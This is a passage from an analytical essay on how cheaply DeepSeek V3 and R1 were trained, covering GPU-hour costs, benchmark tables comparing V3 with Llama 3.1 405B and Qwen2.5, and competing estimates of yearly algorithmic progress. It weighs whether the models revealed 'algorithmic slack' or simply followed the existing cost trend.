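| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
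| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 | 2061 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | – |

R1 is only slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and worse on GPQA Diamond, so the simple first training run produced most of the gain in mathematics and science. The later stages made R1 much better at programming and usable as an assistant.

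Some AIME 2024 problems may have been in the training data as paraphrases, which DeepSeek says its filters could not catch. AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because its problems came out after training. R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average, o1 solved 12.0, and V3 solved 3.3.

### What the $294,000 covers

R1-Zero trained on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek also assumed for V3. R1-Zero's training cost about four cents per answer, including the updates to the model.

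All this took about 5% of the chip time used for V3. Its cost comes on top of V3's, because the reinforcement learning started from a finished base model. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news report, Elizabeth Gibney adds this cost to the roughly $6 million for the base model. The total is still well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost.

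The $294,000 doesn't cover the experiments that led to R1. DeepSeek prepared for the main runs with a 30-billion-parameter model on different chips, Nvidia A100s. It tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which failed to improve on AIME, and then on larger models, which succeeded. It also abandoned two more complicated methods, one in which a neural network scored each step of the reasoning and another in which the model searched through a tree of partial answers, as game-playing programs do. A company that repeats R1's training can skip this work, so $294,000 is closer to the cost of reproducing the method than to the cost of developing it.

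The costs of V3 and R1 are also hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that the internal version of R1 whose answers helped train V3 was built on the older V2.5. DeepSeek then used V3 to rewrite and judge some of the training data for the public R1.

### How much pretraining the gain was worth

Epoch AI also estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match a reasoning model, then divided this by the compute of the reasoning model's probable base model. For o1 and GPT-4o, the gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Other benchmarks and other pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude,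 gave values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

This is a large gain for a single idea. Epoch AI thinks it may exceed the gain from the transformer or mixture of experts, at least on these benchmarks. On the compute-centric measure of takeoff, a factor of 10 covers a quarter of the distance to AGI.

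However, the estimate is rough, and it isn't a measurement of R1. There were too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve, and V3 had already learned from an earlier R1. OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 was built on. Most of the benchmark questions also have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models are best at that kind of question. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement, and the gain in creative writing was very small.

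Reasoning models also cost more to run because they write more tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the improvement between these two models to the training and half to the longer reasoning. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, DeepSeek found that R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens.

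R1's longer output alone doesn't explain its lead, because taking a majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens in total than R1 did and hardly improved the result. But the extra tokens make R1's saving different from V3's. V3's sparse experts make both training and use cheaper, whereas reasoning training avoids a large one-off expense on pretraining but makes each question more expensive to answer.

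### Whether the training added ability or brought it out

R1's reasoning training may have cost little because the base model could already solve many of the problems, though unreliably. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and "creation" for training that enables it to do new things. Either can raise a model's score.

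To tell them apart, researchers usually use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 tries and the trained model solves it every time, pass@1 rises sharply but pass@1,000 barely changes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models trained with reinforcement learning were ahead when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 tries. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

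*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that a base model can get the right answer through faulty reasoning, especially with many tries. When both the reasoning and the answer had to be correct, reinforcement learning helped at every value of *k*. But lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

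A controlled experiment suggests that both results can be right. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, where the base model was already near the maximum. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, did improve pass@128 on longer problems, by up to 42%. When the training problems were much harder, the gain disappeared. The experiment counted an answer only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement. But the models had only 100 million parameters, and a model the size of V3 might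 not behave the same way.

The formula for the advantage helps explain these results. If all 16 answers are wrong, there is no success to reinforce, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training rarely gets past the base model's limit. Training on problems the model can only just solve avoids this, and may enable it to solve harder ones.

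Later studies have mostly found some of both effects. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters newly solved 29 school mathematics problems after a short run of reinforcement learning, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 tries. Longer training modestly improved reasoning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but when the model was fine-tuned first, reinforcement learning improved only its reliability. Yue and colleagues had also trained base models directly and found no expansion in the range of problems they could solve. The results may differ because the newer experiments started from unfinished base models, which had more left to learn. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large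 Reasoning Models* (2026), describes work suggesting the opposite about fine-tuning, that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve only after fine-tuning has taught it the basic skills.

For R1, the evidence for elicitation is indirect but fairly strong. DeepSeek's failures with small models suggest that the method needs a capable base model, and the company concludes that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". The base model's training data seems to matter as well as its size. V3's data contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with some answers by OpenAI's models that appeared on web pages. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1, and it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. That base model can't have learned from o1's reasoning,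 so reinforcement learning can bring out some ability without it.

If elicitation explains most of R1's gain, then base models contained algorithmic slack that a fairly simple method could exploit within weeks. Heavy spending on pretraining would have added to this slack by producing better base models.

### Whether reasoning training stays cheap

The low cost may also reflect how new this kind of training was. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, which reports on a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, puts typical reasoning training at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, when the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would amount to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed V3's chips reached in pretraining, which is within this range. The true figure is probably lower because chips work less efficiently when a model is generating text.

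At this scale, a laboratory can greatly increase reasoning training with little effect on its budget. Ten times R1's reasoning training would have cost about $3 million, still less than V3, and a hundred times would have cost $29 million, five times as much as V3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought about $1 million was enough for major progress at the time, but companies were already working towards spending hundreds of millions. The Decoder reports that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it could catch up with the total compute of the leading models as early as 2026, after which growth would have to slow to about fourfold a year.

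Reinforcement learning may also have diminishing returns. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. According to *How well does RL scale*, this improved performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. The comparison covers only one company's models, and other companies rarely publish the data needed to check it. If the pattern holds more widely, a laboratory that wants another gain as large as the one from V3's base model to R1 will have to pay far more than $294,000.

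## The case that the releases exposed large algorithmic slack

V3 and R1 can be read as evidence that AI companies had been using far more compute than they needed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a moderate version of this view in a December 2024 post, which Simon Willison quotes in his blog note *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*. He wrote that a model this capable normally needed a cluster of about 16,000 chips, and that companies were by then building clusters of around 100,000; DeepSeek had used 2,048. He called this a "joke of a budget", according to Weights & Biases' *DeepSeek V3 Training 671 Billion Parameters with a 6 Million dollar Budget*.

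Karpathy thought V3 suggested that there was "still a lot to get through with both data and algorithms", which is a claim about slack. But he added that V3 still had to perform as well in ordinary use as it did on benchmarks, and that the best models would still need large clusters, which developers had to avoid wasting.

Alberto Romero (2025), in *7 Implications of DeepSeek's Victory Over American AI Companies*, quotes this conclusion and goes further. He says DeepSeek got similar results with fewer and worse chips in less time, and thinks that if all of that could be converted into a single measure, DeepSeek "would easily be at 10x the level of US labs". He gives no calculation for the factor of ten. He also thinks scarcity pushed DeepSeek to change the architecture and algorithms, which in his view Google and OpenAI rarely do. But Google researchers published the sparse-expert technique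 that accounts for most of V3's reduction in training compute.

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI also saw V3 and R1 as evidence about efficiency. Zvi Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek v3* concluded that a model this cheap to train and run can do better than people had thought. In *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher*, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, attributed R1's low cost to many small engineering innovations. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, from the research newsletter Interconnects, described "consistent gains accumulated on careful engineering". If the slack consists of many small improvements, it may be large, but it is unlikely to be exploited all at once, because someone has to find, test and combine them. A single missing insight would be more likely to cause a sudden jump.

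### V3 against Llama 3.1 405B

The best numerical evidence for the slack view is a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, five months before V3. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule of six FLOP per parameter and token confirms this:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The same rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 if one counts only its active parameters, as is usual. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this for another mixture-of-experts model, Trinity Large, counting 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters.

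Llama therefore used about 11.5 times as much compute as V3. Karpathy arrived at a similar factor, 11, by comparing chip time.

DeepSeek tested both models, along with Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows some of the results. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, RACE-High tests reading comprehension, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems. The compute figure for Qwen is calculated from its 72 billion parameters and the 18 trillion training tokens that DeepSeek reports.

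| | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| **Base models** | | | |
| Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.638 | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| MMLU | 85.0 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.3 | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| TriviaQA | 71.9 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| RACE-High | 50.3 | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| HumanEval | 53.0 | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| MATH | 54.4 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
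| **Chat models** | | | |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 51.1 | 59.1 |
| IF-Eval | 84.1 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| MATH-500 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.8 | 24.5 | 42.0 |

If V3 had matched Llama exactly, its compute-equivalent gain over Llama would be 11.5. The gain is larger on mathematics and programming, where V3 is well ahead, and smaller on reading comprehension and ordinary text prediction, where Llama is ahead.

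The base models give a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek trained the chat version of V3 on R1's answers. V2.5's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 31.1 to 37.4 when DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers. That gain is about half of V3's 12-point lead over Llama on the same test.

DeepSeek's scores for the chat version of Llama agree with Meta's own on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so DeepSeek doesn't seem to have treated Llama unfairly. However, Meta reports 88.6 for Llama on IF-Eval, which would put it ahead of V3.

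On the compute-centric measure of takeoff, V3's advantage over Llama, a factor of 11.5, covers a little over a quarter of the distance to AGI. Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training was another factor of about 10. Together they would cover about half the distance, and both became public within a few months. This is the most alarming calculation consistent with the slack view, and it assumes that V3's full advantage over Llama was new to the whole industry.

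R1 also provides some evidence that small models have unused capacity. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models on R1's answers, and Epoch AI lists a score of 55.5% on AIME 2024 for the version with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek measured 9.3% for GPT-4o on the same test. A 7-billion-parameter model could evidently hold far more mathematical skill than earlier training had given it, although DeepSeek needed R1, a much larger model, to produce the answers.

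### Whether Llama is the right baseline

Meta knew about mixture of experts when it designed Llama 3, and its paper cites the 2017 work on it, but Meta chose a dense model "to maximize training stability". The architecture hardly differed from Llama 2's, and Meta attributed the improvement mainly to better data and almost 50 times as much compute. It had therefore accepted a large inefficiency to reduce the risk that an expensive training run would fail. That caution was harder to justify after DeepSeek-V3 was trained without a serious setback. The newsletter Interconnects predicted that Meta would switch within months, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, did use a mixture of experts.

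The five-month interval also makes the improvement look faster than it was. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1, already had fine-grained experts and latent attention. The comparison is between two design traditions that existed at the same time, so it doesn't show an elevenfold improvement between July and December.

Qwen2.5 72B is a more demanding baseline. It came out in September 2024 and used about a fifth of Llama's compute, yet its base model beat Llama's on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH. Llama was therefore inefficient at reaching high scores on these tests, even for a dense model. V3 beat Qwen on every test in the table with 2.4 times less compute. Its gain in compute efficiency over Qwen must therefore be larger than 2.4, but measuring how much larger would require training a bigger Qwen model. But Qwen is much worse than Llama at factual knowledge and at predicting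 ordinary text, so it is a poor baseline for those.

Benchmark scores are also an imprecise measure of training compute. By the rule of six, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B took about a sixth of the compute of the 405B model. The chat version of the 70B model scored 86.0 on MMLU and 68.0 on MATH, compared with 88.6 and 73.8 for the 405B. The gap is small partly because Meta used the larger model to improve the smaller one after pretraining. Even so, if a sixfold difference in compute can produce a gap of only a few points, a near tie between two models is weak evidence of how efficiently they were trained.

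V3 may also have been weaker in practice than on public benchmarks, in which case it did not meet Karpathy's condition. Mowshowitz collected early reports on this. V3 ranked 22nd on AidanBench, which tests whether a model can keep producing different, coherent answers, and users complained that it got stuck repeating itself. On one tester's private set of 10,000 short instructions, it scored 51.7%, about the same as GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.9% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 59%. However, Interconnects reports that V3 reached the top ten on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of anonymous models. V3 was clearly a strong model, but its overall lead over Llama was probably smaller than its lead in mathematics.

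One argument suggests that V3 itself left slack unused. A commenter on *artemium's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, noted that V3 was trained on about 400 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 39 for Llama. He thought DeepSeek could have made a better model with the same compute by choosing a different balance of size and data. But a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, so DeepSeek may have made this tradeoff deliberately.

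He also mentioned a February 2024 paper that estimated the best mixture-of-experts design needs about 20 times less compute than a dense model. He found this hard to believe because the experiments had used at most about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of V3's compute. Still, the suggestion that such a large saving might be possible was public ten months before V3.

### What the closed laboratories already used

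Meta's choices are weak evidence about the efficiency of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models were stronger. If these companies were already as efficient as DeepSeek, the slack was in published methods, and V3 mainly helped developers who relied on those methods.

At least one of DeepSeek's competitors had been using mixture of experts. Google announced in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 had this design, but it didn't disclose the model's size or training compute, so outsiders can't work out how much compute the design saved. DeepSeek's table of chat models leaves the architecture and parameter counts of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet blank.

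SemiAnalysis wrote that leading American laboratories had been training in FP8 for some time. This is consistent with DeepSeek's claim, reported in *How DeepSeek Did It*, that V3 was the first *open* language model to use the format. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, from Second Thoughts, similarly credited DeepSeek with bringing major innovations to "the open literature".

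SemiAnalysis nevertheless thought that DeepSeek had achieved some things the leading laboratories had not, notably latent attention, which had interested many of them, and the use of multi-token prediction at a new scale. It expected Western companies to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. However, latent attention mostly makes a model cheaper to run, and the measured benefits of multi-token prediction were modest. If these were the main methods the leading laboratories lacked, copying V3 would have saved them little training compute.

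Interconnects estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well. It also said that V3 probably performed better for the compute it used than some closed models, but it did not name the laboratories or the models.

Employees of the American companies were less impressed. One researcher told the journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, that DeepSeek's results were within the range one would expect "from standard algorithmic improvement over time". Another said that nothing about them was unexpected. Lovely inferred that American companies might already have reached similar efficiency. However, the researchers were anonymous and worked for DeepSeek's competitors, and they did not say that their companies had matched its efficiency. The companies may not have done so, even if their researchers expected such results.

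Prices provide some indirect evidence. V3's regular price was $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15. Some of that gap may be Anthropic's profit margin, and SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost. Google's cheap Gemini Flash models are more informative. SemiAnalysis pointed out that Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price, and thought Google was unlikely to be selling it at cost. Google's models were probably about as cheap to run as DeepSeek's, but this doesn't show how much compute Google needed to train them.

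Training compute can only be guessed at. Epoch AI puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1 at a speculative 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards. If it is right, OpenAI used about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek for a model of similar strength, which would be evidence of slack at the frontier itself. But Epoch AI offers the estimate in a footnote, and if it is a few times too high, much of the gap disappears. On the available evidence, the closed laboratories had probably already achieved a good part of V3's compute savings, but they could still have been several times less efficient than DeepSeek.

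### Six million dollars against billions

Much of the excitement in January 2025 came from a cruder comparison. The Obsolete Newsletter summed up the popular story as a small Chinese company matching billion-dollar American models for mere millions. This story compared the price of V3's final training run with whole companies' spending on chips, staff, failed experiments and serving customers. SemiAnalysis said this was like treating one item on a product's list of parts as the product's full cost.

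Comparing individual training runs gives a much smaller ratio. At $2 an hour, the chip time for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million, 11 times as much as V3's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Leahy's claim that American companies had spent more than ten times as much on comparable models is closer to the truth, although he gives V3's $6 million as the cost of R1.

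DeepSeek's own spending looks very different when one counts more than the final run:

| What the figure covers | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| Pretraining experiments for V3, at 2 to 4 times the compute of the final run | $11–22 million at the same hourly price | Interconnects |
| One year of DeepSeek's operations | closer to $500 million | Interconnects |
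| Servers | about $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis |
| Operating those servers | $944 million | SemiAnalysis |

The estimate for experiments is an educated guess based on normal practice, in which a laboratory tests ideas in a thousand or more small runs before starting a large one. The annual figure includes the cost of chips and a large staff, as V3's report has 139 technical authors. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created DeepSeek, funded it internally, as ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Edge* explains.

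SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. That leaves some 30,000 for the H20, a later version for the Chinese market that is better suited to running models than to training them. The chips were in several locations, and DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021 as well.

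These numbers are uncertain. SemiAnalysis qualifies its chip count with "we believe" and bases it on its own model of the chip market, whose details it sells to clients. It is more confident that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Interconnects cites estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 A100 equivalents. A Hopper chip of the H100 type is several times as fast as an A100, so the upper end of that range is not equivalent to 50,000 Hoppers. DeepSeek's technical reports describe only the chips used for particular runs. Nvidia said in January 2025 that DeepSeek's computing complied fully with export controls, but did not give a chip count.

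The trade publication The Next Platform, in *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, was also "very skeptical" that DeepSeek had trained V3 from scratch on 2,048 chips, and wanted somebody to repeat the run. The reported chip time is believable under the standard formulas for training compute, and a large total stock of chips doesn't contradict it. Even 20,000 H800s and H100s would provide about 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final run took 1.6% of that.

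DeepSeek's total spending doesn't change the comparison with Llama, since Meta's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP also excludes experiments. But it weakens the popular version of the slack view, in which a small, talented team with hardly any hardware found what larger companies had missed. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, DeepSeek had thousands of chips for testing ideas, and the cheap final run came out of a much larger investment.

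## The case that V3 was on the existing cost trend

The cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling quickly before DeepSeek released V3. If the cost was falling quickly enough, V3 was cheap mostly because of when it was trained, and other laboratories could have trained a similar model for a similar sum at the end of 2024. Dario Amodei made this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, about a week after R1 came out.

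### Amodei's calculation

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less compute. Most of them save a factor of about 1.2, some a factor of 2, and a very few a factor of 10. He then reasoned as follows:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about a factor of 4 a year.
2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should by now cost 3 to 4 times less.
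3. V3 was worse than Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. He put the gap at a factor of about 2, which means that the American companies could have reached V3's level for half the money.
4. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so it would be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as the American models.
5. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. V3's reported $5.6 million was therefore at best in line with the trend, and probably not even that.

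He called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". In his view, the new thing was that a Chinese company had reached that point first.

The calculation slightly favors his case. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, so the gap between the two models was 7 to 10 months, a figure he uses elsewhere in the essay. At 4x a year, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, which makes the expected saving a factor of 4.5 to 6.3 rather than 8. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, the actual saving was a factor of 3.6 to 9, so V3 could have been somewhat ahead of or behind the trend.

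The argument depends heavily on the factor of 2 in step 3. If V3 had been as good as Sonnet, the trend would predict a saving of only 2.2 to 3.2 times, and V3's saving would have exceeded that. Amodei thought a factor of 2 was generous to DeepSeek, but he gave no measurement. At least one independent test also showed a gap between the models, but nobody has converted that gap into a difference in compute.

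Amodei also leads one of DeepSeek's competitors, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. Outsiders can't fully check his argument because he gave only a rough cost for Sonnet. But he is one of the few people who know what a leading American model cost to train. He also credited DeepSeek with real innovations, particularly in the key-value cache and mixture of experts.

The yearly factor of 4 is a guess too. In 2020 his team at OpenAI had estimated 1.68x a year from algorithms alone, and he thought progress had sped up since. His new figure also seems to include cheaper hardware and better use of it. In an interview with ChinaTalk he repeated it as "roughly that, give or take". His other evidence was that Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost all benchmarks, and cost about a tenth as much to use. That is a price drop of about 6x a year, but the price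 of using a model also depends on the company's profit margin.

### Rates estimated from past models

The older of the independent estimates, about 3x a year, comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected test results for more than 200 language models and fitted an equation of roughly this form:

error = *E* + *A* × *N*^(−α) × e^(−*at*) + *B* × *D*^(−β) × e^(−*bt*)

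The error measures how badly a model predicts text, *N* is its number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *t* is the year. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was. The terms with *a* and *b* make each parameter and each token more useful over time. The fitted equation gives how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same error.

This method treats all models of a given year as equally well designed. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that laboratories decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If laboratories with better algorithms train larger models, the equation attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute, and the estimated rate is too low. If laboratories with better algorithms have smaller budgets, as DeepSeek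 did, the estimated rate is too high. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho conceded that his rate could be as much as nine times too fast. He also gave a wider 95% interval, based on updated data, of 1.5x to 64x a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method, which also captures some of the training done after the base model. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale and gave each of 179 models a capability score. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute *F* in a simple way:

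score = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures how good the methods are. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of about 6, or e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168).

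The result is very sensitive to *k*. The first two generations of Llama give rates of 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x, because extra compute seems to have helped those models less, so more of the industry's progress is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least, though they found no good reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1x to 50x. When they looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x.

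According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell by 3.2x a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. This rate is for running models rather than training them, but it is close to the 2024 estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, but that range comes from a 2024 study, so it adds little independent support.

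### A much faster rate for catching up

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper measures catch-up progress directly. For each of a series of capability levels, its author, Aaron Scher, found the models released between 2023 and 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. He took the slope of a line through those models as the rate of progress at that level. The median across levels was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60x. His overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

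Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result was mostly due to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which many people think used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. He suggested giving separate rates for catching up with models like these and with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the two models' influence.

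Shah also objected that the rates for individual capability levels ran from about 2x to 30,000x a year, which suggested to him that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but pointed out that most levels still gave rates well above 3x. Shah also thought that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use. Scher accepted the point about benchmarks and partly accepted the one about reasoning models.

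Their views ended up fairly close. Shah agreed that 3x a year was too low for catch-up progress, and he forecast that the compute needed to reach a certain score would fall by about 13x over the following year. But he expected that measure to overstate what he would call algorithmic progress.

The fast rates make V3 look unremarkable, but they include the help that later developers get from earlier ones. A company at the frontier doesn't have that help, so the rates are less relevant to it.

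### Whether the trend confuses scale with efficiency

Other critics think the standard rates are too high. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), imagines that developers switch to the transformer in 2018 and then change only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the previous design is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the 2024 study's method would yield a tenfold improvement in algorithms since the switch, even though the algorithm stayed the same.

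Byrnes relies on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which suggests that the growth of compute may explain most of the measured progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses that paper's results to estimate the rate of progress if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a very small amount by today's standards. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months (about 1.9x a year) instead of every 7, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to the transformer.

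Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from one correction to the balance between model size and data. He finds Amodei's rate of 4x a year hard to believe, since it would compound to a factor of 16,000 over seven years, and he suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40% because a larger number of chips is harder to coordinate. If engineers then get it back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5x efficiency gain, even though it has only avoided wasting new chips that it already counted as extra compute.

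DeepSeek's DualPipe is partly this kind of gain, and FP8 training depends on newer chips. But most of V3's saving comes from using fewer FLOP per token, which the double counting doesn't affect. If Byrnes is right, the trend needs correcting, and V3 looks better by comparison. At 30% a year, the expected saving over Sonnet would be about 2.4-fold, even including Amodei's factor of 2, and V3 clearly did better. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the 30% rate leaves out improvements in data.

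Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he wrote his essay quickly, but it includes a useful check on Amodei's estimate of 4x a year. Karpathy's nanochat, a small model from early 2026, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5x a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. Amodei's 4x may therefore be too high as a long-run average, though the rate could have been higher around 2024.

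### The sum at each rate

The table applies each rate to two comparisons. The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumes a gap of 7 to 10 months and Amodei's factor of 2 for V3's lower quality, and gives the actual saving in dollars. The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B assumes equal quality, uses the five months between its release and V3's, and gives the actual saving in FLOP.

| Rate per year | Origin of the rate | Expected saving over Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Expected saving over Llama 3.1 405B |
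|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | Compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.9–3.4 | 1.3 |
| 3x | Text prediction, 2024 study | 3.8–5.0 | 1.6 |
| 4x | Amodei's guess | 4.5–6.3 | 1.8 |
| 6x | Combined benchmarks, 2025 study | 5.7–8.9 | 2.1 |
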